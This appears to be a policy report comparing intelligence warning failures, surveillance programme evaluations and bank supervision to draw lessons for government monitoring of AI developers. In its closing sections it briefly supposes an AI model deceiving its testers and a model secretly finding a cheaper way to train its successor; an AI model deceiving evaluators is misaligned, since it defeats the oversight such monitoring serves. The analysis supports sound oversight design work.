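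*Collection*, a later chapter of the WMD Commission's report, describes a "near complete failure" to obtain valuable information about Iraq's weapons from spies, satellites or intercepted communications. Analysts filled the gap with assumptions based on Iraq's past behaviour. The commission considered these assumptions reasonable at first, especially as Saddam Hussein acted as if he had much to hide. But analysts gradually stopped treating them as hypotheses, accepting doubtful evidence that supported them and explaining away evidence that did not.

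They also failed to tell policymakers how weak the evidence was. Much of the case on biological weapons relied on one source, known as "Curveball". CIA officials received new information that cast serious doubt on this source between October 2002 and February 2003, when Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations. They did not pass it on to policymakers, even though Powell was trying to remove every dubious claim from his speech.

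In terms of the warning chain, this was a false alarm that stood out and reached policymakers, and a war followed. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its findings cannot show how far their decision to go to war depended on it. The analysts denied that political pressure had changed their judgements, but the commission thought their working environment discouraged scepticism.

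Collecting more information of the same quality could have made things worse, because analysts were already reading weak evidence as confirmation. The commission instead recommended that, for each important target, a board of analysts and collectors define what they needed to know, identify the gaps and plan how to fill them. This is close to targeted monitoring, although the boards could keep revising their questions.

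Officials who suspect an AI developer of hiding a dangerous model could make the same mistake by treating missing records as evidence of concealment. An innocent company would struggle to prove that the model did not exist.

### Where the chain broke

| Case | Collection | Analysis | Salience | Decision and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Officers read the codes, but nobody located the fleet | Most officials expected an attack elsewhere | Hints about Hawaii were lost among other possible targets | Commanders in Hawaii waited for a clearer signal |
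| United States, 2001 | Agencies had good leads, but not the date or method | Nobody put the leads together | General warnings reached the top, but most of the leads did not | Strong overseas, weak at home |
| Israel, 2023 | The military had the plan, but was watching rockets more closely | Officers judged such an attack beyond Hamas | Leaders heard the warnings | Leaders dismissed them and left the border weakly defended |
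| Iraq before 1991 | Inspectors and spies missed the secret sites | Analysts underestimated the programme | No adequate warning existed | No adequate warning existed |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Agencies obtained very little good evidence | Analysts treated assumptions as findings | The false warning stood out, but the doubts did not | The United States went to war over weapons that Iraq did not have |

Analysis went wrong in all five cases, usually because people trusted an assumption too much. But failures are often hard to assign to one step. For example, an Israeli general who called an assessment a fantasy was both interpreting evidence and deciding not to act.

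Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, offers another way to describe such mixed results. Ikani objects to dividing warnings into successes and failures, because a warning may reduce the harm without preventing it. The typology instead places each warning on a scale in three separate dimensions:

- The analytical dimension is how accurate, timely and usable the warning was.
- The process dimension is how well it travelled to the people who needed it.
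- The political dimension is how receptive decision-makers were and how they responded.

On these scales, the Israeli warnings of 2023 probably rate fairly well on process, since senior people heard them, and very badly on the political dimension. The American leads of August 2001 failed mainly on process. A regulator would need to know the difference, because a faster reporting channel would have helped in the American case but not much in the Israeli one.

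Ikani also expects the dimensions to conflict. For example, an analyst who waits for stronger evidence may produce a more accurate warning but leave less time to act on it. Ikani applied the typology to public records of Britain's warnings about Covid-19, US warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea. Performance often varied considerably between dimensions. Ikani chose the cases to illustrate the typology, so they do not show how often warnings fail on each dimension.

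The EU has no powers to collect intelligence and depends on what its member states send, much as AI regulators depend on developers. Such an organisation could have excellent analysts and receptive leaders and still fail because a member state or company withheld information.

### Can better intelligence prevent surprise?

Betts, a political scientist, argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts traced the major failures mainly to leaders' psychology, and much less to analysts' failure to detect relevant data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. An essay published by E-International Relations, an academic website, quotes Betts's view that decision-makers have made the most crucial mistakes most often, professional analysts occasionally, and collectors of raw information seldom.

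Betts argues that reforms tend to create new problems. If analysts always assume the worst, every threat looks equally serious, and leaders become less sensitive to the real ones. If an organisation appoints a devil's advocate, people may ignore the objections because they know somebody had to make them. *Enemies of Intelligence*, the CIA's review of a later book by Betts, adds that centres combining intelligence from several agencies can reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

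Betts also recorded a damaging false alarm. In May 1973 Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack was more likely than they did in October, when it came. By Betts's account, the chief of staff complained afterwards that, having been wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and so he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right. This is only one case, but it supports the worry that false alarms make later warnings less credible. A particular person can lose credibility, as well as the warning system.

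The E-International Relations essay largely agrees with Betts about 2001. It cites the scholar Stephen Marrin, who called the attacks a failure of policy because two presidents and their advisers already knew that bin Laden was dangerous. The 9/11 Commission accepted that they knew this, but doubted that they understood how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon. Both accounts could be true. In a failure of salience, leaders agree that a threat is serious but still treat it as one of many.

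Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007) put more of the blame on organisations. The CIA had never routinely watchlisted al-Qaeda members, so it is unsurprising that nobody watchlisted Mihdhar. Only 6% of FBI staff worked on counterterrorism in September 2001, although the bureau had named it the top priority three years earlier. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. The government fully carried out 35 of them and took no action on 268, so it is hard to judge from this period whether such reforms work. Zegart agreed with Betts that no system is free of failure, but thought that these agencies were far from the best they could have been.

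In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compares intelligence failures with successes to find out what successful warnings have in common. One comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later, when US forces surprised the Japanese fleet. According to Jamie Sculerati's review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Dahl found that intelligence officers had obtained, analysed and presented information in both cases. The main difference was that Admiral Nimitz and other commanders were willing to believe it before Midway. Dahl concluded that, for conventional military attacks, the hardest part is persuading decision-makers.

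Dahl found a different pattern in terrorism after examining the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa, a failed plot against New York in 1993, and the attacks of 2001. Before the attacks that succeeded, officials often lacked specific information they could act on, and the information they did have was contradictory, so decision-makers paid less attention. According to a summary by START, a consortium of terrorism researchers, Dahl's remedy is better collection of precise information about particular plots, and leaders who are willing to listen. Dahl put less faith in imagination or improved analysis.

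This partly answers Betts. If leaders are more likely to listen to precise warnings, a threat may lack salience because too little information was collected about it. Bush told the commission that he would have acted if his advisers had told him of a terrorist cell in the United States. No one can test that claim now, but a specific address would plausibly have done more to prompt officials to act than another general warning.

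However, Dahl's two groups of cases also differ in who received the warnings. Sculerati notes that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while law enforcement officials want evidence they can use in court and often set aside anything ambiguous. The lack of specific intelligence may therefore have mattered more in the terrorism cases because of who received the warnings. Terrorist attacks on military targets, such as the one on the warship USS *Cole* in 2000, could have helped to separate the two explanations, but the book does not include any.

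An AI regulator could resemble either kind of recipient, depending on whether it may make inquiries on weak evidence or must first prove a violation.

Grabo's distinction between strategic and tactical warning helps connect the two sides of this debate. A strategic warning comes early enough for leaders to prepare, while a tactical one comes when the attack is imminent or under way. Without a strategic warning, agencies may not direct their collectors to the danger, and leaders may ignore or misread a tactical warning. The National Intelligence University (2024) similarly holds that agencies need both "exploratory" warning, which follows the changing range of threats, and "transition" warning, which closely monitors particular ones. This professional doctrine, which is not based on experiments, treats a wide search and a narrow one as successive parts of the same job. It also requires someone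 to deliver the warning persuasively to people with the authority to act.

### Hindsight and the missing successes

All of these accounts come from people who knew the outcome. Wohlstetter wrote, in a passage the 9/11 Commission quotes, that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but has several possible meanings beforehand. An investigator working backwards from the hijackings will soon find a memo about flight schools, whereas an official in July 2001 had that memo among thousands of other documents and had to guess which of them mattered.

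Hindsight therefore exaggerates how much useful information a government had before a surprise, which makes extra collection look unnecessary. It can also make missing information look easier to obtain than it was, because investigators know afterwards which building to inspect or which person to question.

Studying only disasters creates another bias. Suppose a government receives 1,000 warnings of about equal quality over 20 years and dismisses them all, and two of them precede attacks. An inquiry into each attack would find that officials had ignored a warning, and might conclude that they should have listened. It would not examine the other 998 warnings, which officials were right to dismiss, so it could not show how often such warnings are false.

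A high success rate can also mislead. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Each year, worried colleagues predicted war and he told them they were wrong. He claimed to have been mistaken only twice, presumably about the two world wars.

Successful warnings are also harder to find. Grabo points out that a disaster that does not happen attracts no attention. Ikani finds that research on warning still concentrates on isolated failures. Dahl's comparisons reduce this bias but cannot remove it, because researchers can study only the successes that left a public record.

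US intelligence both failed and succeeded in the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1962 estimate, US analysts wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would not place nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to Gomez, they also advised continued surveillance in the same estimate in case they were mistaken. US intelligence then found the missiles. Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, compared the two crises to learn how such dangers might be foreseen. The United States had kept looking for something its experts did not expect in Cuba, but had not done so in Hawaii. This is a good argument for collecting some information on dangers that seem unlikely, although the surveillance of Cuba had a specific target.

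### What more collection could have changed

Another hundred general warnings would probably have made little difference in 2001. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, told the 9/11 Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts studying the bin Laden threats instead of two. Extra reports would have given those two analysts more to read without giving the domestic agencies a plan. After the attacks, US agencies nevertheless began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk.

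Israeli officers had Hamas's attack plan but thought it was a fantasy, so more information would also have helped little unless it could change their minds. Closer monitoring of Hamas's commanders might have shown that they were preparing to carry out the plan. But the same officers would have had to interpret that evidence, and they had explained away the signs they saw the night before the attack.

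Failures of salience or response occur when nobody reads a report, believes it or knows what to do about it. Collecting more information does not fix these failures and may make them worse. Grabo observed that abundant evidence can even make analysts suspicious, because they expect an enemy planning a surprise to try to hide it.

But some failures came from missing information, and closer attention to the available information would not have prevented them. Inspectors who saw only declared sites could not have found Iraq's secret programme by reading the declarations more carefully. The WMD Commission also cites India's 1998 nuclear tests, which surprised the United States. A study found that agencies had collected little on the test sites, partly because military needs had a higher priority. Satellites and analysts are in limited supply, so broad collection on one subject can leave a gap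 in another.

The commission also examined Libya, where US agencies correctly assessed the nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. They had used new techniques to penetrate the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. This better collection, aimed at a specific target, helped the US government press Libya into dismantling its programmes.

The five cases suggest that the most valuable missing information was often the answer to a particular question, although they are famous cases rather than a random sample and cannot show how often each kind of failure occurs. In August 2001 the FBI asked the British government for help with Moussaoui, but British officials were dealing with many other terrorism inquiries and did not treat the request as a priority. Two days after the September attacks, the British government obtained intelligence that he had attended an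 al-Qaeda training camp, and passed it to the United States the same day. Ressam, the man arrested at the Canadian border, was already cooperating with American investigators, but they did not ask him about Moussaoui until after the attacks, when he recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan camps. The commission believed that either answer would have been enough to get the search of Moussaoui's laptop approved.

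## What evaluations of surveillance programmes found

The bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which began after the 2001 attacks, is one of the few broad programmes that outside reviewers with access to secret files have checked case by case. Other reviews cover the narrower programme that replaced it, a separate targeted programme that gathers emails and calls, and similar powers in Britain. Nobody ran broad and targeted collection side by side, but several reviewers asked whether a targeted request would have produced the same result.

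### Bulk telephone records

Under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected nearly all the call records of certain US telephone companies. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In *Statement of David Medine*, Medine (2014) told Congress how analysts used them. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a number was associated with terrorism. Analysts could then look up that "seed" number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts one step further out. If every number had 75 contacts, the third step from one seed would reach about 420,000 numbers.

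The collection was broad, but every search began with a phone number that someone already suspected. The programme did not test whether analysts could find unknown terrorists by looking for unusual patterns in everybody's calls.

Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan federal agency with five members. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) drew on classified briefings, secret court opinions, inspectors' reports and a demonstration at the NSA. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism "success stories" involving the telephone records or Section 702, the targeted programme. Twelve involved the telephone records. For each of the 12, the Board asked what the records had contributed and whether a more tailored request could have achieved the same. It classified the cases using seven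 kinds of success, and a case could count as more than one.

| Kind of success | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helping to rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
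| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The agencies had chosen these cases to show the programme's value, so it probably did no better in other cases.

Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA uncovered it by monitoring a single known al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepting emails to him that asked about explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi abandoned the plot after learning that he was being watched. The telephone records supplied a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the accomplice.

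The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone number in Somalia associated with the terrorist group al-Shabaab, and found an indirect link to a number in San Diego. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin and found that he and three others were sending money to the group. The FBI had investigated him before and closed the case for lack of evidence, and his number had already come up in other investigations. The Board thought agents might well have found him anyway, though it conceded that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to work.

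The Board applied the same test to the claim that bulk records could have located one of the 2001 hijackers in San Diego. He had been calling a safe house in Yemen whose number the NSA already knew, so the government could have asked US telephone companies for records of calls to and from that one number.

Some officials defended the programme as insurance, worth having even if it had not yet stopped an attack. The Board replied that the programme had given no advance notice of the subway plot or of the attempted bombings of an airliner on Christmas Day and of Times Square. This is fairly weak evidence against the insurance argument, because a system that could catch 40% of such plots would still miss three in a row about a fifth of the time. Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed the recommendation to end the programme. Brand argued that its value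 could not depend only on whether it had already been the key to stopping an attack. The insurance argument is harder to rebut for rare catastrophes, but it could justify almost any collection unless its supporters can explain how the system would detect the danger.

### The narrower successor

Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. Under the Act, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval for each number or other search term. With approval, it could obtain records up to two steps away from that term. Even with only 11 targets in 2018, the NSA received more than 434 million records, some of them duplicates.

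The successor programme cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019, when the NSA stopped using it. In 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board disclosed that the programme had led to only 15 intelligence reports, or nearly $7 million per report. The programme gave the FBI new information only twice. In one case agents looked into a person and took no further action, and the other led them to open an investigation.

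Two Board members attributed the low yield partly to changes in technology since the original programme. Many people had moved from ordinary calls to messaging apps, which do not appear in telephone companies' call records. Narrowing the search did not help much because the records had become less informative. A targeted indicator of AI research could lose its value in the same way if, for example, researchers moved their work to a system it did not measure.

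### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers the content of communications as well as records about them. Intelligence agencies choose foreigners they believe to be outside the United States and require US companies to hand over messages to and from particular email addresses or telephone numbers. Although the agencies choose targets individually, the programme covers hundreds of thousands of people a year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

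The Board's second report of 2014 was much more favourable than its first. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, Section 702 had provided the first clue to an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about 20 more it had helped an existing investigation. The Board counted well over 100 arrests. Most of the successful investigations had begun with close surveillance of one person whom officials had good reason to suspect. Cook, who had voted to keep the telephone programme, said in remarks quoted by FedScoop that Section 702 had also helped the government understand how terrorist organisations were led and what they were planning.

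By 2023 the Board had new members, who again agreed unanimously that Congress should renew the law. Lawfare reports that they also agreed on the need for stronger oversight, but on little else. Much of the disagreement concerned searches of the collected messages for information about Americans. The Board thought the surveillance of chosen foreigners was clearly valuable, but the majority found that officials had offered "little justification" for the intelligence value of these searches, in words quoted by the Brennan Center, a group that campaigns for limits on surveillance.

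A White House advisory board reviewed the programme the same year and applied a looser test. It concluded that information from Section 702 was likely to inform every substantial national security decision, according to JURIST's *White House advisory board report calls for reforms to intelligence gathering procedures* (2023). In 2026, members of Congress's intelligence committees said that about 60% of the president's daily briefing came from the programme, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. These claims show that officials use the information often, but not how many decisions would have been different without it or how many of the same facts another source could have supplied.

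Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of a temporary director of national intelligence. Collection has continued because, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains, the surveillance court approves it a year at a time and its March approval is still valid. That approval expires on 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House has passed an extension to April 2029, but the Senate voted in June not to take it up. In early December, Congress was still deciding whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill and whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans.

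The director of national intelligence testified in November that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially after the lapse in June, so comparing the months before and after would show very little about the value of collection.

### Britain's bulk powers

Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) reached a more favourable view of broad collection. David Anderson, a barrister, was then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. Parliament was debating a bill to put the intelligence agencies' bulk powers on a clearer legal footing, and the government asked him to assess whether the agencies needed these powers. He worked with another barrister, a technical expert and an experienced investigator, all with access to secret material. They studied about 60 cases supplied by the agencies, read internal assessments of what the powers could and could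 not do, and questioned about 85 intelligence officials.

The review covered four powers:

| Power | What the agencies do | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Collect communications as they travel across networks | Proven operational case |
| Bulk acquisition | Obtain telephone and internet records from communications companies | Proven operational case |
| Bulk personal datasets | Keep databases in which most people are of no interest | Proven operational case |
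| Bulk equipment interference | Hack large numbers of devices or systems abroad | Distinct case, not yet proven |

A power had an operational case if it was useful for the agencies' work and other methods could not adequately replace it. Anderson found that alternatives, where they existed, were often slower, less effective, more dangerous, more expensive or more intrusive. He considered terrorism and other work, including cyber defence, espionage, organised crime and child sexual abuse. The government had not asked him whether the benefits justified the intrusion, which was a question for Parliament.

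Bulk acquisition is the closest British equivalent of the US telephone programme, but the two reviews disagreed sharply about how useful such collection was. One likely reason is that MI5, the British security service, used its bulk records as part of its routine work. It made 20,042 applications to use them in 2015 alone, while the NSA searched from about 300 seed numbers in a year. A reviewer of the British programme therefore had many more chances to find a case in which the data had helped. The British agencies also kept the data for only 12 months, compared with five years in the United States, which suggests that most of its value did not depend on very old records.

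The agencies supplied Anderson's cases, as they did the Board's. This weakens his conclusion more than the Board's, because a hand-picked sample with no good examples is strong evidence against a programme, while one full of good examples shows only that the programme sometimes works. Sixty cases can't show how often analysts searched the data and found nothing. However, Anderson's test required only that the powers sometimes achieve important things that other methods could not.

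### Questions about the past

The National Research Council committee concluded in 2015 that no software could fully replace bulk collection for answering questions about a newly identified target's past. If an agency discovers today that someone is a terrorist, it can study that person's earlier calls only if somebody recorded them. The committee thought that faster and better targeting could reduce the need for bulk data. It did not judge whether greater privacy would justify losing some historical information.

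This is a logical argument about what bulk collection can do that targeted collection cannot, more than a finding about results. The Board found no case in which it mattered that the US telephone records went back five years. The argument also leaves open who should keep the data, since telephone companies already hold many old records for billing and the government can ask for them later.

### How terrorism investigations began

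In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, written for the think tank New America, Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) started with suspects rather than a list of successes. They examined 225 people recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups whom US authorities had charged with terrorism since September 2001, and looked for what had started each investigation.

Bulk telephone records played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8% of the cases, or four people. Section 702 accounted for 4.4%, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority for 1.3%. Most investigations began with traditional methods, such as informants, tips from families and communities, and targeted intelligence work. Counting across the cases avoids relying on examples the agencies chose, and it compares surveillance with everything else that might have prompted an investigation.

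But the study used only public sources, such as court records and news reports, and for many cases these did not show how the investigation began. Prosecutors may also have left secret surveillance out of court documents. The study counted only people charged in the United States, which excluded most of the successes credited to Section 702. In about 40 of the cases in the Board's second report, both the plot and the suspects were entirely foreign. Counting how investigations began also leaves out information that helped later or spared investigators a false lead.

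### Why the evaluations disagree

The two American reports of 2014 found targeted collection under Section 702 more useful than the bulk telephone programme, but the two programmes also differed in what they collected. The agencies could read a Section 702 target's messages, whereas they could learn only from the telephone records that two numbers had been in contact. The reports therefore don't establish that targeting explains the difference in usefulness, and the pattern is less clear when programmes are sorted by both how they collect information and what they collect.

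| | Records of who contacted whom | Content as well |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk | US telephone records: little value. UK bulk acquisition: proven case | UK bulk interception: proven case |
| Targeted | US successor programme: little value | Section 702: high value |

The American telephone programme produced little both before and after Congress narrowed it. Section 702 surveillance succeeded using the content of communications, which can reveal a plan in a way that a list of calls rarely can. This suggests that the kind of data mattered at least as much as how broadly it was collected. The British results show that bulk collection can be useful even when the records contain no content, at least where an agency uses them for many purposes.

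The reviewers also judged success by different standards. The Board asked what the telephone records had contributed that nothing else could, and required that contribution to be large enough to justify holding records on almost every American. It therefore gave little weight to the seven cases in which the records confirmed what the FBI already knew, though an investigator might reasonably value a second source for an important fact. Anderson also considered alternatives, but he counted a power as useful if it was faster or safer than they were, without asking whether the improvement justified the intrusion. The White House advisory board's standard was lower still, since almost any widely used source would meet it. If the Board had applied that standard to the telephone records, it could have called all 12 cases successes.

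Secrecy makes these differences hard to resolve. Anderson and the Board saw classified files that outsiders cannot check, while New America's researchers used public sources, which omit much of the relevant information. Even reviewers with full access depend on what agencies record. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, the surveillance court has criticised the government in an unpublished ruling for using filtering tools to search for Americans' messages without logging the searches. Nobody could audit those searches or include them in a count of how often searching helped.

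A reviewer's independence matters more when readers cannot see the evidence. In April 2026 the Board's staff issued another report praising Section 702. The Board then had only one member, a Republican, because President Trump had pushed the three Democrats to resign the year before. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that civil liberties groups doubted the findings. The staff may well have been right, since earlier bipartisan boards had also found the programme valuable, but their report is weaker evidence of that than a bipartisan one would have been.

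### What carries over to AI developers

In surveillance, "targeted" refers to who is watched rather than how much is collected. Under Section 702, agencies choose each target carefully and then collect that person's messages on every subject. The telephone programme collected one narrow kind of information about almost everybody. Governments already know which nine or so AI developers to watch, and the dispute is about how much to collect from each. Wide access to a single developer's documents and staff therefore resembles surveillance of one Section 702 target more than it resembles the telephone programme.

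On this comparison, the American evidence supports broad collection from AI developers more than it first appears to. Investigators found unknown plots by studying a few known people closely, without predicting what those people would write about. An embedded assessor who can read what Norwell's researchers write might likewise discover a danger that nobody had put on a list. By contrast, monthly totals of computing use, like telephone records, show that something has happened but seldom why.

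The comparison with AI developers has limits. Terrorism suspects usually did not know that anyone was reading their emails, whereas a developer knows who its assessors are, and its staff can move awkward conversations elsewhere. Officials also had reason to suspect the people in the successful cases, but they would monitor most AI developers simply because of their size. Millions of routine work messages may contain far fewer signs of danger than an al-Qaeda courier's messages, so false alarms would remain a problem.

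The Board's finding that telephone records mostly duplicated other information applies poorly to AI developers. The records added little because the FBI already had informants, surveillance teams and the power to demand records about a named suspect. A US official has no comparable way to find out how many changes to Norwell's training system a human expert reviewed. Broad collection might therefore reveal more in AI than it did in counterterrorism, at least at first. But a legal power to ask Norwell that question would also provide the answer, and would cost much less. The fairest comparison for any broad system is with good targeted powers, which most governments do not yet have over AI developers.

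Targeted requests worked well for telephone records partly because the companies holding them had nothing to gain by hiding, for example, that a customer had called Yemen. Norwell would be answering questions about itself, so officials would need spot checks or interviews to test its answers. They would not need a copy of everything in advance, as long as Norwell could not destroy or rewrite the originals after receiving a question.

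The National Research Council's point about the past therefore supports proposals like ARI's, under which companies keep records that officials can open later. If officials learned in week 13 that Norwell's model had found a much cheaper way to train its successor, they could use preserved logs to see what the model had been doing in week 9. Checking the logs would still come too late for a danger that develops within days, and it would not reveal anything the company never logged.

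Anderson's strongest reason for bulk powers is weaker for companies that a government can legally compel to provide information. British agencies often had to study people overseas who would not answer questions and whose communications providers might be beyond the reach of a British court order. The US government can require answers from an American developer if Congress gives it the authority, but it cannot easily do the same to DeepSeek. Officials may have to rely on intelligence agencies to learn about foreign developers, which makes the case for broader collection closer to the one Anderson accepted.

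In five of the 12 cases on the Board's list, telephone records helped to rule out an American connection. Ruling out connections could be more useful for AI than it was for terrorism. If one developer discovered that its model had been deceiving its testers, officials would quickly want to know whether the other eight developers had the same problem. Terrorism investigators needed a large database to get a quick answer because there were millions of possible suspects, but officials could ask eight companies the same day. A reassuring reply would be of little use unless the company had actually checked.

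Evaluators of surveillance programmes had trouble reconstructing what each source had contributed. AI regulators could avoid some of this trouble by recording, whenever a warning led to an inquiry, where the warning first came from (a required figure, a routine document, an assessor's question or a whistleblower) and whether another source already held the same fact. They would also need to record the inquiries that found nothing. After a few years there would still be few cases, but the evidence would not depend on which successes an agency chose to present.

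## What reports and inspectors achieved in banking and nuclear power

Bank and nuclear regulators watch companies they already know, whereas counterterrorism agencies were looking for unknown people, so the regulators' record is a closer guide to monitoring AI developers. In both industries officials can demand almost any document and question almost anyone. Banks also send the US government millions of reports about their customers, so we can compare close supervision with mass reporting.

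### How bank supervisors work

Supervisors of a large bank combine light, continuous monitoring with occasional in-depth examinations. For the monitoring, the bank sends daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures on its business lines, risks and internal controls. Supervisors spend most of their time reviewing these figures, and they regularly meet the bank's people, from board members to specialists. For an in-depth examination, they pick a topic, such as how the bank would raise cash in a crisis, and examine the underlying records. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, plans and evaluates this work for each bank every year and assigns a dedicated team to each of the largest banks.

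Examiners mostly check whether a bank manages its own risks well, and leave individual loans to the bank. When they find a weakness, they send the bank a formal finding, and the bank must fix the problem. If it doesn't, they can lower its rating, restrict its growth or take enforcement action, which ranges from a private agreement to a public order.

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics complained that supervisors had focused so closely on individual banks that they missed dangers spreading between them. Supervisors responded with stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe shock, and with more examinations that covered several banks at once.

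### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to leave quickly. The Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, then reviewed its own conduct and found that its examiners had recorded serious weaknesses well over a year before the bank failed.

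| Date | What supervisors recorded | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Weak planning for a rush of withdrawals | Issued six formal findings |
| May 2022 | Ineffective board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Issued three more |
| August 2022 | Deficient governance and controls | Lowered the bank's rating, and began work on an informal enforcement agreement |
| October and November 2022 | Poor management of the risk from rising interest rates | Met senior managers, then issued a formal finding |
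| February 2023 | Rising rates were hurting some banks, including this one | Briefed the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors |
| March 2023 | The bank failed | Had still not delivered the agreement, after more than seven months |

When it failed, the bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

The review gives several reasons why supervisors acted too late. The bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, which moved it into a group of larger banks with stricter supervision, and the new team needed time to assess it. Supervisors kept rating its ability to meet withdrawals as satisfactory after the six findings of 2021. They had noticed problems with interest-rate risk in earlier examinations but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They also put off acting while they collected more evidence, although the weaknesses were already clear. American Banker's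 *Fed's Barr* summarizes the review as concluding that supervisors saw mismanagement months before the collapse but did not appreciate how critical the risks had become.

Some of the blame is disputed. Michael Barr, the official who led the review, argued that a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a specialist's commentary on bankregblog, calls these conclusions the most interesting in the review but also the vaguest. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* rejects the review's criticism of the looser rules for midsize banks introduced in 2018, and instead blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's own monetary tightening. An institution that reviews itself may well prefer explanations that blame an earlier policy. But both sides accept that supervisors made mistakes, and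 the dates of the findings are documented.

In the warning chain, collection worked, and most of the failure was in salience, decision and response. The length of the list of open findings may even have hidden the important ones. A finding about internal audit and a finding about surviving a run on the bank each count as one open item, but only the second describes how a bank can fail in two days. Two figures that the bank already disclosed would have shown the danger more clearly: the share of deposits without full insurance, and the losses on the bank's bonds, which by the end of 2022 were roughly as large as its shareholders' equity. An alert that combined them might have singled out the bank, although it is much easier to choose the right two figures after the collapse.

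### Millions of suspicious-activity reports

US banks and other financial firms must file a suspicious-activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which they must report even when they don't suspect a crime.

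FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) put the ten largest filers' share of suspicious-activity reports at about 45%, which works out at more than 500 a day from each on average. Spending half an hour on every report would require about 1,250 full-time officials. In practice, investigators search the reports in a database when they already have a name or an account in mind.

FinCEN does not give the share of reports that anybody used. The available figures measure different things:

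| Measure, fiscal year 2025 | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of the data by officials | 63.9 million | Whether the search found anything; 61.4 million came through agencies' own linked systems |
| Tax-crime investigations whose main subject appeared in a filing | 88.6% | Whether the filing made any difference |
| Tax-crime investigations that began with a filing | 11.7% | Filings that helped later |
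| Suspicious-activity reports naming subjects of five FBI programmes | About 20,000 | Every other agency and programme |

The FBI figure equals about 0.4% of a year's reports. It understates overall use, because hundreds of other agencies search the same data and a report may become useful years after a bank files it. The 11.7% is the most informative figure because it counts cases that might not have existed otherwise. About nine in ten of those cases began with a suspicious-activity report. Mass reporting therefore starts roughly one in ten of the full set of investigations, which is a real benefit, but several million reports start none. FinCEN also cites a survey in which 90% of users said the data helped them find new leads, but it warns that the response rate was low.

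The same system includes a targeted method. Officials who reasonably suspect someone of terrorism or money laundering can ask nearly 14,000 financial institutions whether they hold that person's accounts. In 2025 they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. This yield is far higher than that of the reports, but investigators can use the method only once they have a suspect. The two methods serve different purposes, much as the National Research Council found for bulk and targeted interception.

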